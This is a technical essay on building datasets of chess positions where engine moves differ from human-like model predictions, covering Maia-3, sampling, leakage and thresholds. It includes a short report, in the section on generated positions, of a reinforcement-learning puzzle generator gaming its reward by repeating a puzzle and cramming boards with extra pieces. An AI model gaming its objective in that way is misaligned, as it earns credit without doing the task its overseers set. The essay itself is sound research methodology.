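Using Matilda itself as the human-like model would remove some of the false disagreements, but Matilda tends to assign too high a probability to the engine's move in positions where players chose a different one, which are the cases a builder most wants to find. In the 2800+ positions of this kind, its log loss was 3.8% worse than Maia-3's.

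Top players are scarce, and Maia-3's training data put everyone rated above 2600 in one band, with the same quota of games as a single 100-point band lower down. The model still accepts any rating up to 5000. Carlson gave it three fixed positions and raised the rating from 2400 to 3200. In a middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 65% to 27%, which he considers far too large a change for the data to support. The lost probability goes to other moves, so an engine move could cross a 10% limit only because the dataset builder chose a different rating.

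Many high-rated accounts aren't human. Carlson found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made 59 to 77% of the moves in unfiltered data from players rated 2900 to 3000, and 76 to 98% above 3000. A model trained on such data will predict engine moves as if they were human moves, which hides disagreements with the engine. After removing these accounts, Carlson found only 154 people rated above 3000 in two years of games.

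There are also too few games to detect such errors reliably. Maia-3's standard test set has 205 positions from play above 2850. Suppose the model gives one move in each position a 3% probability. If it is calibrated, players would choose about six of those moves on average, but the count could easily be three or ten by chance. The researchers added newer games to measure accuracy at this level, and a calibration test would need even more.

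### Choosing the rating

The model's rating setting determines which players' gaps in knowledge the dataset records. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the average rating on Lichess was about 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000. With the model set to 1500, the pipeline will collect many standard sacrifices and endgame techniques that any grandmaster knows.

A stricter rule excludes these by requiring the engine's move to be unlikely at every rating:

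maxᵣ p(m* | s, r) ≤ t

Here m* is the engine's move, s is the position, r runs over the rating settings, and t is the limit. The example below applies the rule to invented figures with a limit of 5%.

| Engine's move | At 1100 | At 1500 | At 2000 | At 2500 | Unlikely at every rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard sacrifice | 2% | 8% | 31% | 58% | No |
| A quiet regrouping move | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | Yes |
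| An ugly pawn capture | 24% | 13% | 6% | 3% | No |

The rule removes the sacrifice because strong players know it, and it keeps the regrouping move. The pawn capture is harder to judge. Beginners often play it, perhaps because it wins a pawn, while experts avoid it, perhaps because it breaks a principle they trust. If the engine is right, the experts' knowledge is misleading them, which may make this position more interesting than the second one. A rule based only on the highest rating would keep it.

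Tang and colleagues tested how often the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating. It did so in only 27% of positions with Maia-2 and about 1% with the original Maia. One tiny dip between neighbouring rating bands is enough to fail the test, so the probability probably rises in general in many of Maia-2's other 73%. Even so, dataset builders can't assume that a move unlikely at 2500 is also unlikely at 1100, and should store the probability at several ratings instead of a single label for whether the move is likely. Changing the opponent's rating altered Maia-2's top choice in at most 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for the player's own rating, so setting the two equal is a reasonable default.

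A claim about "every rating" covers only the ratings the model can distinguish. The original Maia stops at 1900, and Maia-2 and Otter put everyone above 2000 into one group that mixes good club players with grandmasters. Maia-3 is the only one of the four with finer settings for strong players, and these are dependable up to roughly 2600. Most top grandmasters are rated higher than that. The accounts in Carlson's case studies include Magnus Carlsen's at 3121 and Alireza Firouzja's at 2918.

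Maia-3 was also trained on fast games, so a move that is unlikely at every setting is one that strong players rarely choose in blitz. Some of them would find it if they had an hour. The strict rule therefore narrows the dataset to moves that even strong players tend to miss in fast games. Someone would still have to show the positions to grandmasters to find out whether they know the idea.

Because the KataGo network takes the year as an input, it allows a comparison that the chess models don't. A builder could run the same position with a year from before AlphaGo's 2016 match and with 2023, the newest setting. A move that is unlikely at the earlier setting and common at the later one may be something professionals have since learned from engines. This would give some idea of which kinds of machine knowledge people pick up, but Carlson used the year only to match the date of each game, and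 it isn't yet known whether the network is precise enough for this comparison.

### Does a low probability mean that a move is hard to find?

A human-like model may give a move a low probability because players see it but prefer another, or because the model is wrong about human habits such as retreating. The probability alone can't rule out either explanation, so a dataset builder needs separate evidence that the move is hard to find.

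The original Maia study came closest to testing difficulty. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict blunders, again with a threshold of 10 percentage points, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They then restricted the task to positions that hundreds of people had faced and asked whether a significant fraction of those people would blunder. The network beat the baselines on both tasks, so difficulty is at least partly predictable from the board. However, this network was trained to predict mistakes, so its success doesn't show that a low probability from Maia identifies the same positions.

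The same study found that all the models, including Maia, predicted moves more accurately when the best move was much better than the second best. Many of these moves are obvious, such as taking back a piece, and a large gap in quality usually makes a move easier for people to find. Positions where the gap is large but the model predicts that people will miss the best move are exceptions, so collecting them carries an especially high risk of collecting the model's own errors.

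The builder can check the human-like model directly on positions that hundreds of people have faced, by comparing the predicted probability of the engine's move with the share of players who chose it. This requires no assumptions about similar positions, but positions faced that often come mostly from openings, where players often repeat moves from memory.

Lichess's puzzle difficulty ratings could provide another check on whether low probabilities measure difficulty. If they do, the first moves of highly rated puzzles should get lower probabilities than those of easy ones, even among puzzles with the same theme and length. The match won't be perfect, because puzzle solvers, unlike players in a game, know there is something to find. A move with a low probability and an easy puzzle rating is probably one that people can find but don't think to look for. If the puzzle rating is also high, people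 are more likely to lack the idea, though the move may just require a long calculation.

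## Where the positions come from

A human-like model predicts best in positions like those it was trained on, so the source of the positions affects how much a builder can trust the low probabilities it assigns to moves. Positions can come from online human games, master games, engine self-play, or a generative model. Only online games closely match the training data of Maia and its successors.

### Online human games

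Lichess makes every rated game on its site free to download. By the end of June 2026, it had counted 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess, about 6% of them with Stockfish evaluations. According to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), 10,000 games gave roughly 500,000 usable test positions, about 50 per game. At that rate, the whole database would supply nearly 400 billion positions, far more than anyone could analyse.

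Researchers usually leave out openings and positions reached in time trouble. The standard test set for Maia-3 omits the first 10 moves of each game, because players can easily memorise them. It also omits everything after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, because hurried moves are noisier. Maia Chess dropped the first 10 plies, or five moves by each side, while *Chessformer* describes dropping 10 moves, which would normally mean 20 plies.

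These rules come from tests of move prediction and work a little differently in a search for disagreements. People may play an engine's opening move from memory without understanding it. The human-like model still gives the move a high probability because people play it, so the builder misses the position. A cut-off at a fixed move number is a crude remedy, because known lines in popular openings can run past move 20, while those in odd openings end by move 4. Most positions in real games occur only once, according to Maia Chess, so a builder could instead drop any position that appears in more than, say, 50 games.

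The time rule matters less for the collection itself, since the pipeline uses the model's prediction and ignores the move in the source game. Its main side effect is to remove endgames, because players in a three-minute game often reach them with only seconds left. A builder could put those positions back, but Maia-3's developers also left moves under time pressure out of its training, so its predictions for them may be less reliable. Lichess's standard files include clock times only from April 2017, but a builder can apply the rule to older games by using a separate export with clock times, which covers games from 2013 to 2021.

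Average players dominate the database. To even out the ratings, Maia-3's developers went through the games in chunks of 20,000 and took at most 10 from each of 22 rating bands, which kept no more than 220 games per chunk, or 1.1%. With billions of games available, a builder can discard just as large a share.

The most serious limitation of human games is that they contain only the positions people reach. If players avoid a type of position because they don't know the plan that makes it good, a search through their games will rarely find positions of that type.

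Lichess also offers two collections that save engine time. One has 6,057,356 puzzles from human games, but only one move may work in each puzzle, which excludes quiet moves that bring a modest improvement. The other has 394,669,566 positions that users analysed in their browsers, to whatever depth their computers reached. In the sample entry, a search to depth 31 narrowly ranks a pawn advance first, while searches to depths 34 and 36 rank a bishop move first and score it more than a pawn higher than the shallower search did. Such evaluations are good enough for a first sorting. The evaluations stored with games also need some care, because Lichess warns that many from parts of December 2016 and the summer of 2020 may be wrong.

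### Master games

Master games are slower and better played, but much scarcer. Havanur (2026) counted 11,866,453 games in MegaBase 2026, a commercial database that goes back to 1475. Lichess also offers 1,146,297 games from tournament broadcasts for free, almost all with Stockfish evaluations. The broadcasts include weaker players (the sample game pairs a grandmaster with someone rated 1885), so anyone who wants only master games has to filter by rating.

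Slow grandmaster games are useful for checking what strong players find when they have hours to think. Suppose Maia-3, set to a 2500 rating, gives the engine's move less than a 5% probability in each of 1,000 positions from these games. If the grandmasters played the engine's move in 300 of them, many of the apparent gaps in knowledge came from blitz habits or model error.

A surprising move in a modern master game may have been prepared at home with an engine. Clock times are some help in spotting these moves, since a player who makes a strange move within seconds has probably seen it before. Engine preparation is almost entirely absent from games played before the 1990s, although players then also knew less about the openings.

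The 30-second rule doesn't work for these games. In the Lichess sample game, each player started with 90 minutes and gained 30 seconds per move. The weaker player had 48 seconds left by move 31, serious time trouble in a slow game, but his clock never fell below 30 seconds. A dataset builder would need a higher limit, or one based on the time spent on each move.

### Engine self-play

Engines reach positions that people never do, including some that depend on plans people don't know. Schut and colleagues used 1,308 AlphaZero games. A larger collection needs a way to vary the games. An engine that always chooses its top move, with a fixed node count and a single processor thread, will play the same game every time it starts from the same position, so repeated runs add no new positions.

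The usual solution is to start from varied openings. For its engine matches, *Chessformer* used a book of 2.6 million unbalanced openings from human games, compiled by the Stockfish project. Unbalanced openings suit matches because they produce fewer draws. A dataset built only from them would contain too many positions where one side is already better, so a builder would probably want balanced openings as well. Another option is to sample the first few moves from the engine's policy.

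As a self-play game goes on, its positions become less like those in the human-like model's training data. The model may then spread its probability over many moves. If a position has 30 legal moves, an even spread gives each of them 3.3%, so any move the engine chose would fall below a 10% limit, and the pipeline would record a disagreement even if most people would find the move. The model could also give a high probability to a move people wouldn't play, such as a standard capture that any player would see loses a piece.

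A builder can compare how often disagreements occur in self-play and in human games, using positions with similar material, evaluations and numbers of legal moves. A higher rate in self-play could come from model error, or from engines reaching positions that people understand less well. Running two human-like models, such as Maia-2 and Maia-3, gives a little more information. If their predictions are similar in human games but very different in self-play, at least one model is unreliable in self-play. They may still share errors, since both learned from Lichess games.

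The best way to test the model's predictions on self-play positions is to show the positions to people. Suppose a builder takes 200 self-play positions where the model gives the engine's move 3% on average, and shows each to one player of the right rating. If the model is right, about six players should choose the engine's move. If 30 do, many of the disagreements are false. The players should have about as much time as in the games the model learned from. The test should also include positions from human games for comparison, because people may look harder for unusual moves when they know they are in an experiment.

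With Maia-3, a builder can also leave out the game history. In self-play, that history consists of engine moves, which are unlike the model's training data.

### Positions written by a generative model

*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* and the technical study behind it, *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, describe a Google DeepMind project that produced about 4 million new positions. The researchers trained several networks on more than 4 million Lichess puzzles. The main one wrote each position as a string of text, one symbol at a time. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn a higher reward. A position earned the reward if it had a single best move and that move was counter-intuitive, judged mostly by how deep Stockfish had to search before settling on it.

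The network soon learned to earn the reward without making good puzzles. It repeated one successful puzzle and filled boards with extra queens and knights. Some positions were hard for engines only because the defender could give a series of pointless checks. The researchers gave no reward for boards with more of any piece than a game starts with, or for puzzles too similar to earlier ones. They also penalised the network for straying too far from what it had learned from Lichess. These measures reduced the problems without removing them.

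Reinforcement learning raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%. Only 0.03% of positions from ordinary Lichess games passed, so positions from the final network were about 80 times as likely to pass. That advantage matters less when billions of games are available, though it could still save a lot of engine time.

To make a booklet from the 4 million positions, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*) ranked the positions by reward, sorted them with programs that detect themes such as sacrifices and underpromotions, and reviewed the top 50 for each theme by hand. They sent the booklet to three experts: Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler.

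The experts were generally positive. They liked the combinations of themes and the way some solutions used the whole board, but they found some positions trivial and others unrealistic. They also thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies, and Levitt judged the compositions not yet good enough to win prizes. The technical study calls these reviews exceptionally positive, which seems too strong.

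The three experts rarely chose the same favourites, but all of them admired one puzzle. White gives up both rooks so that a badly placed queen can travel to a1, in the far corner, and join the attack from there. Sadler found the queen's retreat typical of engines and hard for people to spot. The retreat resembles AlphaZero's Qc1 in that respect, and a disagreement dataset should contain positions like this one.

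The experts saw only a hand-picked selection, so their praise is weak evidence of the quality of a typical generated position. Some of the themes also came from books by Avni and Levitt, who may have been especially receptive to puzzles that illustrated those themes.

In a separate test, eight players with Lichess ratings of 2000 to 2400 rated 10 puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. All the puzzles had passed the tests for a single solution and counter-intuitiveness. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* reports these averages:

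| Source of puzzles | Realism | Creativity | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.05 |
| The booklet | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.12 |
| Lichess puzzles | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Generated, selected automatically | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

The automatically selected puzzles scored lowest for realism, although the study's discussion wrongly ranks the Lichess puzzles last. With only 10 puzzles per source, the difference between 2.28 and 2.53 could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the experts' complaint. This matters because a dataset of millions of positions would have to rely on automatic selection.

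Unrealistic positions cause the same problem as self-play, because the human-like model has seen few boards like them. Maia-2 can at least take them as input, since it doesn't need the game history, which Tang and colleagues left out partly so that the model could handle puzzles. Generated positions are therefore a reasonable supplement to a dataset, as long as the builder labels them and tests the model on them separately.

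### Taking few positions from each game

Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single move. If the engine's move starts a queen regrouping that the human-like model doesn't predict, the two may disagree for several turns in a row. A dataset that keeps all of these positions records the same idea several times.

Repetition also makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose a builder draws 10 positions from each of 1,000 games and finds disagreements in 20% of the 10,000 positions. The number of independent positions that would give the same certainty is roughly:

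effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of positions, m is the number from each game, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same game. A correlation of 0 means the result for one position doesn't help predict the results for others in its game, and 1 means all ten positions from a game always give the same result.

| Correlation within a game | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error on the 20% |
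|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.1 | about 5,300 | ±1.1 points |
| 0.5 | about 1,800 | ±1.8 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Treating the positions as 10,000 independent cases gives the margin in the first row, whatever the real correlation is. At a correlation of 0.5, the true margin is more than twice as wide. A builder who doesn't know the correlation can draw 1,000 games at random from the sample, allowing repeats, recalculate the percentage, and repeat this many times to see how much the percentage varies with the games drawn.

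*Chessformer* reports a margin of error of ±0.1 percentage points for Maia-3's accuracy. This matches what the formula for independent positions gives for its test set, although many of the positions came from the same games. The real margin is probably somewhat wider, but still far too small to account for Maia-3's five-point lead over Maia-2.

Maia-3 was trained on up to 32 positions per game, but repetition in training mostly just wastes effort. A disagreement dataset can have a much stricter limit of one position per game, which would still yield 10 million positions from about 0.13% of the Lichess database. To estimate how common disagreements are, the builder should pick that position at random before running either model. Picking the largest disagreement in each game is fine for collecting examples, but it inflates the estimated rate and favours positions where one of the models has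 made an error.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Researchers may use the finished dataset to train another model, perhaps one that predicts where people will miss the engine's move. If they split the positions at random into training and test sets, the positions at moves 24 and 25 of the same game may end up in different sets. The new model can then do well on the test by recognising the game. Assigning each game to a single set prevents this form of leakage.

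The same game can still enter the dataset twice. A tournament game may appear in both MegaBase and the Lichess broadcasts, and a Lichess puzzle may come from a game that is also in the collection. Lichess lists the source game for each puzzle, so puzzles are easy to match to their games. Different games can also reach identical positions, so the builder should check for exact matches across the two sets. At the highest ratings, it may be worth splitting by player too, because a few people with fixed habits play so many of the games.

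Positions from the human-like model's training data can also leak into the dataset. If Maia-3 was trained on a position where the player happened to play an engine move that people rarely find, it may have memorized that choice and give the move far too high a probability. The pipeline would then wrongly reject the position. If the player chose another move, the model may give the engine's move too low a probability, creating a false disagreement.

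The simplest precaution is to use games played after the model's training data ends. Maia-3's training games date from January 2023 to July 2025, and its standard test games are from 2022, so the two sets don't overlap. Only the extra games from August and September 2025, which the developers added to test very high and very low ratings, come after the training data. Testing on later games also shows whether the model stays accurate as the way people play changes.

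This precaution is easy to take because Lichess added about 993 million rated games between August 2025 and June 2026. Maia-3 was not trained on master games from slow tournaments, so their dates matter less, although its training data will still include well-known openings.

### Balancing by game phase and evaluation

A random sample contains each kind of position as often as it occurs in games. After the usual exclusions, it probably has many middlegames, few endgames, and many positions where one side is winning so easily that the choice of move hardly matters.

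A builder can correct this by grouping positions by the phase of the game and how even the position is, then taking an equal number from each group. The number of pieces left indicates the phase better than the move number does, since players sometimes exchange queens by move 8. To measure how even a position is, the builder can use the engine's win probability for the player to move. One band might cover 40 to 60%, another 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%, and a third everything more one-sided. With three phases, these bands give nine groups.

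Closely balanced positions deserve the most attention, though the choice of move doesn't always matter in them. Some endgames, for example, are drawn whatever either player does. Positions where the player to move is worse are also worth keeping, because people may not know how best to defend them.

Balancing the sample changes the overall rate of disagreements. Suppose 80% of the source positions are middlegames, with a disagreement rate of 1%, and 20% are endgames, with a rate of 3%. The overall rate in the source is 1.4%, but a sample with equal numbers of each would give 2%. The builder should record how common each group was in the source so that users can reweight results to match it.

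## Measuring disagreement and setting thresholds

The simplest way to find disagreements is to compare the two models' top moves and keep every position where they differ. This needs no threshold. However, many positions have several good moves, and the models can choose different ones without disagreeing about anything important. If five moves are equally good and each model picks one of them at random, their choices will differ 80% of the time.

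*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) covers a similar case with QUEEN, a language model that takes in the board through a Leela network and explains its moves in words. The test used 1,000 positions where at least five moves had a win probability within 3 percentage points of Stockfish's best move. QUEEN and Leela chose different moves in 538 of them. In 391 of those 538, QUEEN's choice was among the top five moves. The other 147 choices were not necessarily bad, since more than five moves can be within 3 points of the best.

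Bhaskar and his co-authors wanted to show that QUEEN wasn't just copying Leela's top move. The result supports them, and it also shows how often top moves can differ when the choice matters little. On a separate set of 1,000 positions from human games, only 2.9% of QUEEN's moves were at least 10 points worse than Stockfish's best. The two sets are too different to compare directly, but a rule that counts only differences that make the position much worse will clearly keep far fewer positions.

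Requiring the human-like model to give the engine's move a low probability doesn't solve the problem either. In a quiet position with 20 reasonable moves, most will get less than 5%, including the one the engine happens to rank first. The builder also needs to know how much the choice matters.

### From centipawns to win probability

Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, give the formula that Lichess uses to convert centipawns, on a scale from −1 to 1. As a percentage, it becomes:

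W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

Here c is the evaluation in centipawns for the player choosing the move, and W is that player's win probability. A level position gives 50%. The curve is steepest there and flattens as either side gets further ahead, so the same loss in centipawns can have very different effects:

| Evaluation falls from | to | Win probability falls from | to | Loss in points |
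|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | 0 | 59.1% | 50.0% | 9.1 |
| +300 | +200 | 75.1% | 67.6% | 7.5 |
| +500 | +400 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 5.0 |
| +800 | +700 | 95.0% | 92.9% | 2.1 |

A filter that required a difference of 100 centipawns would accept all four cases, so it would collect many positions where the player is winning easily and the choice of move hardly matters. A player who falls from +800 to +500 loses about 9 points, roughly the same as one who falls from +100 to 0, although the centipawn loss is three times as large.

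Leela doesn't need this formula, because its value v already runs from −1 to 1 and converts to a percentage as 50 + 50v. However, a 10-point difference in Leela's percentages may not mean the same as a 10-point difference in Stockfish's, since the two are calculated differently. A builder who switches engines should choose the threshold again.

### Three measures of disagreement

Let m* be the engine's move, h the move that the human-like model considers most likely, and p(m) the probability that the model gives to a move m at the chosen rating. W(m) is the win probability after m, according to the engine. The three measures are:

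- **Probability of the engine's move:** p(m*)
- **Move gap:** W(m*) − W(h)
- **Expected loss:** Σ p(m) × [W(m*) − W(m)], summed over all legal moves

The first measure estimates how many players would choose the engine's move. The move gap is how much worse the most popular move is than the engine's move, and the expected loss is the average of this difference across all the moves players choose.

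Suppose a position has only four legal moves, with these invented figures:

| Move | Evaluation | Win probability | Human probability | Cost in points | Human probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's move | +120 | 60.9% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Natural capture | +20 | 51.8% | 55% | 9.0 | 4.97 |
| Check | 0 | 50.0% | 30% | 10.9 | 3.26 |
| Another quiet move | +100 | 59.1% | 11% | 1.8 | 0.19 |

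The engine's move has a human probability of 4%. The capture is the most likely human move, so the move gap is about 9.0 points. The last column adds up to an expected loss of about 8.4 points. All three measures indicate a disagreement that matters.

They can also give conflicting answers, as in these four invented positions:

| Position | Probability of engine's move | Move gap | Expected loss |
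|---|---|---|---|
| Many moves are almost equally good | 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Players split between the best move and a blunder | 40% | 20 | 9.0 |
| The best move is the favourite, but most players miss it | 35% | 0 | 13.0 |
| The favourite is a mistake, but most players avoid it | 3% | 15 | 5.2 |

In the first position, the low probability is the only sign of disagreement, and a misleading one. In the second, the gap is large because the blunder is slightly more popular than the best move, even though 40% of players find the best move. The third position has no gap because the engine and the model have the same top move, but it has the highest expected loss of the four because the other 65% of players choose moves that each lose 20 points.

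The fourth position is the hardest to classify. Only 3% of players choose the engine's move, but another 67% choose moves just 1 point worse, so most players handle the position well. To detect such cases, a builder can add up the human probabilities of all the moves within, say, 2 points of the best. In the worked example, this raises the figure from 4% to 15%, because the other quiet move is only 1.8 points worse. The position would pass a 10% limit applied to the engine's move alone but fail the same limit applied to all good moves combined. If the two quiet moves begin the same plan, excluding the position seems right, since more players know the idea than the 4% suggests. If they begin different plans, the builder may want to keep it.

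When collecting possible machine knowledge, it makes sense to require both a low probability and a sizeable gap. Expected loss is more useful for ranking the positions that remain, because it changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, whereas the gap can jump. If two moves have probabilities of 31% and 30%, a tiny change in the model can make the second one the most likely move, and the gap then depends on a different move.

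Expected loss takes more engine time because the engine must evaluate every move that people might play. A builder can save time by evaluating only the most likely moves that together cover 95% of the model's probability. The remaining moves can't add more than 5% of the best move's win probability, which is about 3 points in the worked example. Expected loss also depends on how well the model predicts unlikely blunders. If the model wrongly gives 10% probability to moves that lose 40 points, it adds 4 points to the expected loss of a position that people play well.

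### Cut-offs in published work

The studies of chess puzzles use a uniqueness rule. It requires the best move to be ahead of the second best by at least 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 25 percentage points:

W(best move) − W(second-best move) ≥ 25

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* follows the method of Lichess's puzzle generator and says the value of 0.5 was chosen empirically. It applies the rule to the whole solution, not just the first move. Selkee and colleagues use the same value and report that 95% of Lichess puzzles pass. They also use a stricter version that excludes positions where the solver is losing and most one-move solutions. Their figures imply that about 79% of the puzzles pass this version, so even minor conditions can remove many positions.

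Under the Lichess formula, a gap of 25 percentage points in win probability requires a difference of at least 277 centipawns, close to the value of a knight or bishop. No position can pass if the second-best move is above about +298 centipawns, because its win probability is then over 75%. This usefully excludes positions that are easy to win anyway.

The uniqueness rule compares the engine's two best moves, while the move gap compares the engine's move with a human's. The worked example fails the uniqueness rule by a wide margin because its two best moves are almost equally good. It is still a sensible disagreement position because most players choose neither move.

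Bhaskar and colleagues call a move a mistake if it lowers the win probability by 10 percentage points or more. The original Maia study and *Playing Dumb* use the same threshold to define a blunder. In a level position, a drop of that size equals a loss of about 110 centipawns.

Press and Golubev wanted positions where one move keeps a modest advantage and another loses it. The best move had to score between +75 and +125 centipawns. The alternative had to score between −125 and +50, at least 75 centipawns below the best move and no more than 50 below the second best. The last condition presumably rules out absurd alternatives. In a disagreement dataset, the human-like model would supply the alternative, making this condition unnecessary.

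| Rule | Moves compared | Difference in points | Smallest difference in centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness rule in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* | Best and second best | At least 25 | 277 |
| Mistake as defined by Bhaskar and colleagues | Best and the one played | At least 10 | 109 |
| Test positions of Press and Golubev | Best and a chosen alternative | About 6.7 to 22.6 | 75 |

The ranges in the first and last rows don't overlap. Every position in Press and Golubev's test would fail the uniqueness rule, although both kinds of study were meant to find positions where one move is clearly better than another.

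### How the motif study built its test positions

Press and Golubev used their positions to test explanations of engine moves. They represented each explanation as a motif, a short piece of code that checks whether something is true of a position, such as whether White has a passed pawn. A good motif should be true of positions that follow from the better move and false of those that follow from the worse one.

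The researchers took 100 random positions from master games, leaving out those with a forced checkmate or an overwhelming advantage. From each position, Stockfish played out two lines, one after the best move and one after the alternative. It played both sides for at least six plies and stopped at the first quiet position, where neither king was in check and no immediate tactic would win material. The researchers discarded any line that had not reached a quiet position by ply 16.

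From each quiet position, they explored several continuations of up to 12 more plies, considering up to six of Stockfish's highly ranked moves at each turn. They kept 12 quiet positions in which the advantage remained and 12 that followed the weaker move. The player to move was always the same as in the original position.

These 24 positions weren't enough, because a motif could separate the two groups by accident. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true after the better move and false after the weaker one, but it didn't explain the advantage. So the researchers added eight more positions. Each began along a good continuation, but the player with the advantage later lost it by making a weaker move. The pawn was still on d6 in such a position, which showed that the motif was irrelevant.

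A language model saw four positions of each of the first two kinds and proposed motifs. The researchers tested the motifs on eight unseen positions of each of the three kinds and took the lowest of the three accuracies as the score. Eight language models scored an average of 0.08 out of 1 when asked directly for motifs. The researchers' method, which builds a library of motifs and then picks from it, scored 0.24. The score reached only 0.66 even when they used the test answers to pick the best of the library motifs selected by all eight models. A modest advantage may therefore have no simple explanation in many positions, although the models may also have missed some good explanations.

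The construction would suit a disagreement dataset well. Its two groups of later positions show what a 7-point gap between two moves consists of, which can't be seen from the number alone. Each starting position requires a lot of engine analysis, so a builder could probably do this for only a selection of the final dataset.

### The case against large gaps

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of their AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) explain why they didn't select puzzles by the difference in value between moves. AlphaZero's value estimates are noisy, and requiring a large difference would leave mostly tactical positions. They also decided against keeping only positions where AlphaZero's policy puts most of its probability on one move. That filter would also leave mostly tactical positions, because strategic positions often offer several reasonable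 plans.

They don't give any counts to support this, but the puzzle studies provide some evidence. Selkee and colleagues score how counter-intuitive a move is mainly by the search depth at which Stockfish first finds it. To qualify, a move that captures nothing needs a depth of at least 7, and a capture needs more, up to 13 for taking a queen. Only 2.3% of the Lichess puzzles that met the uniqueness rule qualified, so in almost all the others Stockfish found the solution within a few moves' search. The Lichess generator has other rules, so the large gap may not be the only cause. Filtering with a human-like model would remove the easiest of these puzzles, but many of those left would probably be harder tactics.

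Schut and colleagues also had problems because they set no minimum gap. In one endgame, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to play the rook or the king to e1. AlphaZero's analysis ended in a draw, and the researchers concede that the puzzle was uninformative because many other moves were viable. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, so a player could lose a point for choosing an equally good one.

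In another position, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to g4 and forced a draw. The grandmaster objected that many other moves also drew and would have given the opponent chances to make mistakes. The value gap was at or near zero, and the human choice was arguably better in practice. Even a threshold of 2 points would probably have removed both positions.

The researchers also checked their puzzles by having AlphaZero play out each position against itself, and kept the position only if the results matched its value estimate. They also required the predicted result to stay the same throughout the lines they showed the grandmasters. These checks help establish that AlphaZero judged the position correctly, but they don't show that the other moves were worse.

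They also made some use of value gaps. The inferior lines they used to find concepts had to be at least 0.20 worse in value than AlphaZero's preferred line, have clearly fewer visits in the search, or both. On a scale from −1 to 1, 0.20 is 10 percentage points.

Their argument is strongest against thresholds as high as 25 points. A lower threshold might work for cases like the Qc1 position. The grandmaster who analysed it chose Rxh5 and thought it led to equality. If that is right, and if the strategic move Qc1 does preserve White's advantage, there is a real gap in value between the two moves, and a threshold of about 5 points might well keep the position in the dataset.

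### Why small gaps need more checking

Small gaps are harder to trust because each one is the difference between two uncertain evaluations. Suppose each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors are independent. The gap then has an error of about 4.2 points (3 × √2). If every true gap were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the human move is in fact at least as good as the engine's would be:

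| Measured gap | Chance that the human move is as good or better |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 17% |
| 8 points | 3% |
| 12 points | 0.2% |
| 25 points | Practically zero |

The real risk is probably higher, because tiny true gaps are much more common than large ones. Many of the measured 4-point gaps will be smaller gaps that errors have inflated, and these tend to shrink when the engine searches again.

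For a 4-point gap to be as reliable as a 12-point one, the error must be a third as large. If each evaluation were the average of independent measurements, that would take nine times as many measurements. A longer engine search can repeat the same misjudgement, so the ninefold figure is only a rough guide to how quickly the work grows as the threshold falls.

Press and Golubev accepted a gap of 75 centipawns for their 100 test positions, which they examined in detail. To find general motifs, they needed 200,000 positions labelled as winning or losing, and they used a wider gap. The winning positions were between +125 and +250 centipawns and the losing ones between −250 and −125. This left at least 250 centipawns between the groups, so a small evaluation error couldn't move a position from one to the other.

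A disagreement dataset could similarly include positions with gaps from about 5 points upwards, label them by gap size, and check the smallest gaps most thoroughly. Researchers who need clean labels could then use only the largest gaps, while those interested in strategy could start lower. Storing the evaluations and human probabilities would let each user choose a different threshold later.

### Choosing a threshold from a checked sample

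Jenner and colleagues chose their cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles. A builder can do better by checking a larger sample by hand and plotting yield (the number of positions a threshold keeps) against precision. Raising the threshold on the gap usually increases precision and reduces yield.

The sample should include positions from every range of gaps. If the builder draws it at random from the whole collection, small gaps will dominate and there will be too few large ones to judge. Suppose the engine's move has a human probability below 5% in 65,000 positions with a gap of at least 2 points, and an expert checks 100 positions from each range. The invented results are:

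| Move gap | Positions | Real disagreements among 100 checked | Real and strategic among 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 points | 40,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 to 10 points | 15,000 | 50 | 35 |
| 10 to 20 points | 6,000 | 70 | 30 |
| Over 20 points | 4,000 | 85 | 10 |

The last column leaves out positions that a short tactic decides. The builder can now estimate what each threshold would keep, weighting each range by its number of positions:

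| Minimum gap | Yield | Precision | Share that are real and strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4,000 | 85% | 10% |
| 10 points | 10,000 | 76% | 22% |
| 5 points | 25,000 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 points | 65,000 | 36% | 21% |

The highest threshold gives the best precision but keeps only about 400 strategic positions. A threshold of 5 points keeps about 7,450, and they make up the largest share of the collection at that threshold. Lowering it to 2 points adds another 6,000, along with 34,000 unwanted positions. With these figures, a 5-point threshold suits someone studying strategy, and a 20-point threshold suits someone who needs reliable labels.

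Actual data could give a very different pattern. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for an engine and a human-like model, so we don't know whether strategic positions become rarer above 10 points. Measuring one would show whether Schut and colleagues were right about large gaps.

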